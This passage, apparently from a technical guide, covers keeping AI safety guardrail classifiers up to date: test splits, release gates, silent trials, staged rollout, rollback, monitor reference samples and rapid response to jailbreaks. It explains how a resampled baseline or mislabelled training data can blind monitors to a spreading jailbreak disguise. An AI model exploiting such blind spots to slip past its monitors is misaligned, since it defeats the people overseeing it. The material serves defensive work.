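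If you keep all the old data after a policy change, outdated labels will train the guardrail on the old rules. *Case as Judge* describes a system in which moderators look up the cases that a policy change may affect and correct their labels and explanations. A guardrail's training and test sets need the same corrections before each retraining run.

### Testing the new version

The test data have to be separate from the training data, and a random split is not enough. If 280 phishing requests use the same disguise and half of them go into each set, a guardrail can pass the test by learning one phrase. Pal and colleagues keep near-copies, related conversations and variants from the same attack campaign on the same side of the split. Training on earlier messages and testing on later ones also helps, because the new version will have to handle messages that don't exist yet. A team that tries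 ten versions and keeps the best-scoring one should then test it on fresh messages, because part of its lead is probably luck.

Sangfor releases a version if its F1-score is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new training data. If the version fails for any other reason, the system trains the model further, focusing on its remaining errors. After a second failure, people take over.

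These rules are clear and easy to automate, but a guardrail can have a high F1-score and still produce many false blocks. On a test set that is half harmful, a guardrail with 95 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate has an F1-score of exactly 95. At the hypothetical service, that false-positive rate would mean almost 50,000 false blocks a day if it held for ordinary traffic. Small losses can also add up, because five retraining rounds that each lower the score by 4 points would all pass. It is better to set separate limits for recall and false blocks, as Sandoval and Topcu do in their acceptance test, and to compare each candidate with the best earlier version as well as the current one.

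*A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a stricter gate for document classifiers. The operator lists the classes where errors are most serious, and a new version can't go live if its F1-score on any of them is lower than the current version's. It also must not do worse on a fixed test set kept out of training, and automatically triggered versions wait for review. However, a rule with no tolerance will reject many good candidates. With five such classes, a new version that is exactly as good as the old one will score lower on at least one of them by chance about 97 percent of the time, assuming ties are rare and the classes vary independently. A small tolerance and a larger test set for the most serious harms would avoid most of these rejections.

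The person or program that proposes a change should not also approve it. At Uber, the program that proposes changes to the guardrail's rules can't alter the test labels, approve its own proposals or put them into production.

### Trial run, staged release and rollback

A version that passes the tests can next run silently on live traffic, as at Uber, while the old version still decides what to block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's low refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was measured in a month-long trial of this kind. A low refusal rate suggests that the classifier rarely blocks harmless requests, but it doesn't show how much harmful content the classifier misses.

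Labelling a sample of the messages on which the two versions disagree shows how the new version changes the number of misses and false blocks. Suppose that on one day the new version would block 1,000 messages that the old one passed, and pass 390 that the old one blocked. Reviewers label 200 from each group and find that 60 percent of the new blocks and 10 percent of the new passes are harmful. The new version would then catch about 600 more harmful messages and miss about 39 that the old one caught, a net gain of 561. It would add about 400 false blocks and remove about 351, a net increase of 49. The comparison excludes messages that both versions pass, so it doesn't measure how many harmful messages both miss.

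The operator can then release the new version to 1 percent of accounts. Assigning whole accounts keeps a user from getting different verdicts on the same message. If this group sends 10,000 messages a day, a doubling of false blocks from 50 to 100 is obvious within a day. But a fall in recall from 90 to 70 percent raises daily misses only from 2 to 6, which nobody would notice without looking for them. A staged release therefore mainly catches crashes, software faults and false blocks, and it can't replace the recall test.

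Rollback is quick only if the team has kept the old model together with its threshold, settings and reference sample. Each Sangfor version starts from the base model, so the team can discard a bad version without affecting the next one. The team also has to remove the bad training examples, or the next version will learn from them again. Any narrow rule that compensated for the old version's failures should stay on until the team has confirmed that the new version works.

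### Resetting the reference sample

A new version of the classifier gives the same messages different scores, so a monitor that compares its scores with the old reference scores will raise an alarm even if the traffic has not changed. If the operator has kept the text of the reference messages, it can score them again with the new version. It can then compare these scores with the old ones to see what the update changed, and with the new version's scores for today's traffic to see how the traffic has changed. If the operator has deleted the text for privacy reasons, it has to collect a new sample.

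The reference sample may need new messages anyway, because retraining does not change what people write. In Xin and colleagues' experiment, the share of identity attacks was 3.3 percentage points higher than in the reference sample, and the limit was 0.5. Updating the classifier would not change that difference, so the same alarm would go off at the next check. The update would end the alarm for misses without a reset, because it cut misses from 7.7 percent of the new comments to 6.1 percent, below the reference sample's rate of about 6.5 percent. An operator can therefore reset the measures that describe traffic, but should leave the limits on errors unchanged so that a guardrail that has become worse is not held to an easier standard.

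Resetting the monitor's reference sample on unchecked traffic can make an attack look normal. Suppose a disguise that the guardrail misses began to spread three weeks ago and now accounts for 400 messages a day. A new reference sample made from the past 30 days would contain about 8,400 of them. The monitor would raise an alarm only if the attack grew well beyond that level, and it might also raise one when the attack stopped.

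Sangfor's system for finding new types of harm has a similar weakness. It looks for groups of at least 30 conversations that are unusually far in meaning from anything in the training set, and people decide whether each group is harmful. After every update, it recalculates what counts as unusual, so that a type of harm the guardrail has learned no longer appears as new. This makes sense if the labels were right, but if the disguise entered the training set with the label "safe", the guardrail would learn to pass it and the system would stop reporting it.

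*WAPP* evaluates a partial remedy for firewalls, which is to filter out untrusted traffic before learning what normal traffic looks like. For a guardrail, the operator could leave out accounts it later banned and conversations a second detector flagged, then audit a sample of the rest. The audit should include some of the lowest-scoring messages, since an attack that fools the guardrail will get a low score. It also makes sense to wait until the new version has been live for a week or two, in case the team has to roll it back.

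### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

All these precautions take time, while a jailbreak can spread in days. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes accepting that some jailbreaks will work and focusing on blocking each one soon after it appears. A language model writes many variations on an observed jailbreak, and the team fine-tunes the guardrail on these together with harmless queries. Using just one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, this method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless queries rose only slightly, partly because the researchers reset the threshold to keep the guardrail's refusal rate where it had been.

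Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of this approach on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version of its classifiers. Anthropic divided the prompts by date and trained on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of the attacks in the later half fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Dividing by date makes this a fairer test than a random split, but the later attackers may have reused methods from the earlier half, so the result is stronger evidence about variations on known jailbreaks than about new kinds. Anthropic expects that some future jailbreaks will get around these defences entirely, and that the new defences needed could take weeks or months to develop.

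The quick fix also raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9 to 21.5 percent, probably because the classifier had started to block general biology more often. Anthropic thought that adding harmless examples of advanced biology would correct this.

Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, but putting it into production could take days. In an emergency, an operator could shorten the silent trial. The hypothetical service handles about 42,000 messages an hour, and the old version wrongly blocks about 208 of them. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate would add about 42 wrongly blocked messages an hour, enough to detect within an hour if both versions run on the same messages. An hour is too short to reveal a problem limited to one rare subject, so the full trial should continue after the release.

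Ming and colleagues report similar speed in regular use. Their system adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. It dealt with 14 of the 15 threats that came up between April and June 2026. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that write the training examples were weak. An operator with users in many languages should expect more failures like this, and they may occur in the languages where the guardrail already performs worst.

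Someone has to find the jailbreak before any of this can start. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This forecast relied on noticing them quickly, through rewards of up to $26,000 for people who report them, outside firms that watch forums and black markets, and stronger classifiers that check conversations afterwards. At the hypothetical service, a weekly audit that always caught a new disguise would find it an average of three and a half days after it appeared. Auditing daily would cut that delay by three days, which is longer than Sangfor's system usually needs to retrain its guardrail.
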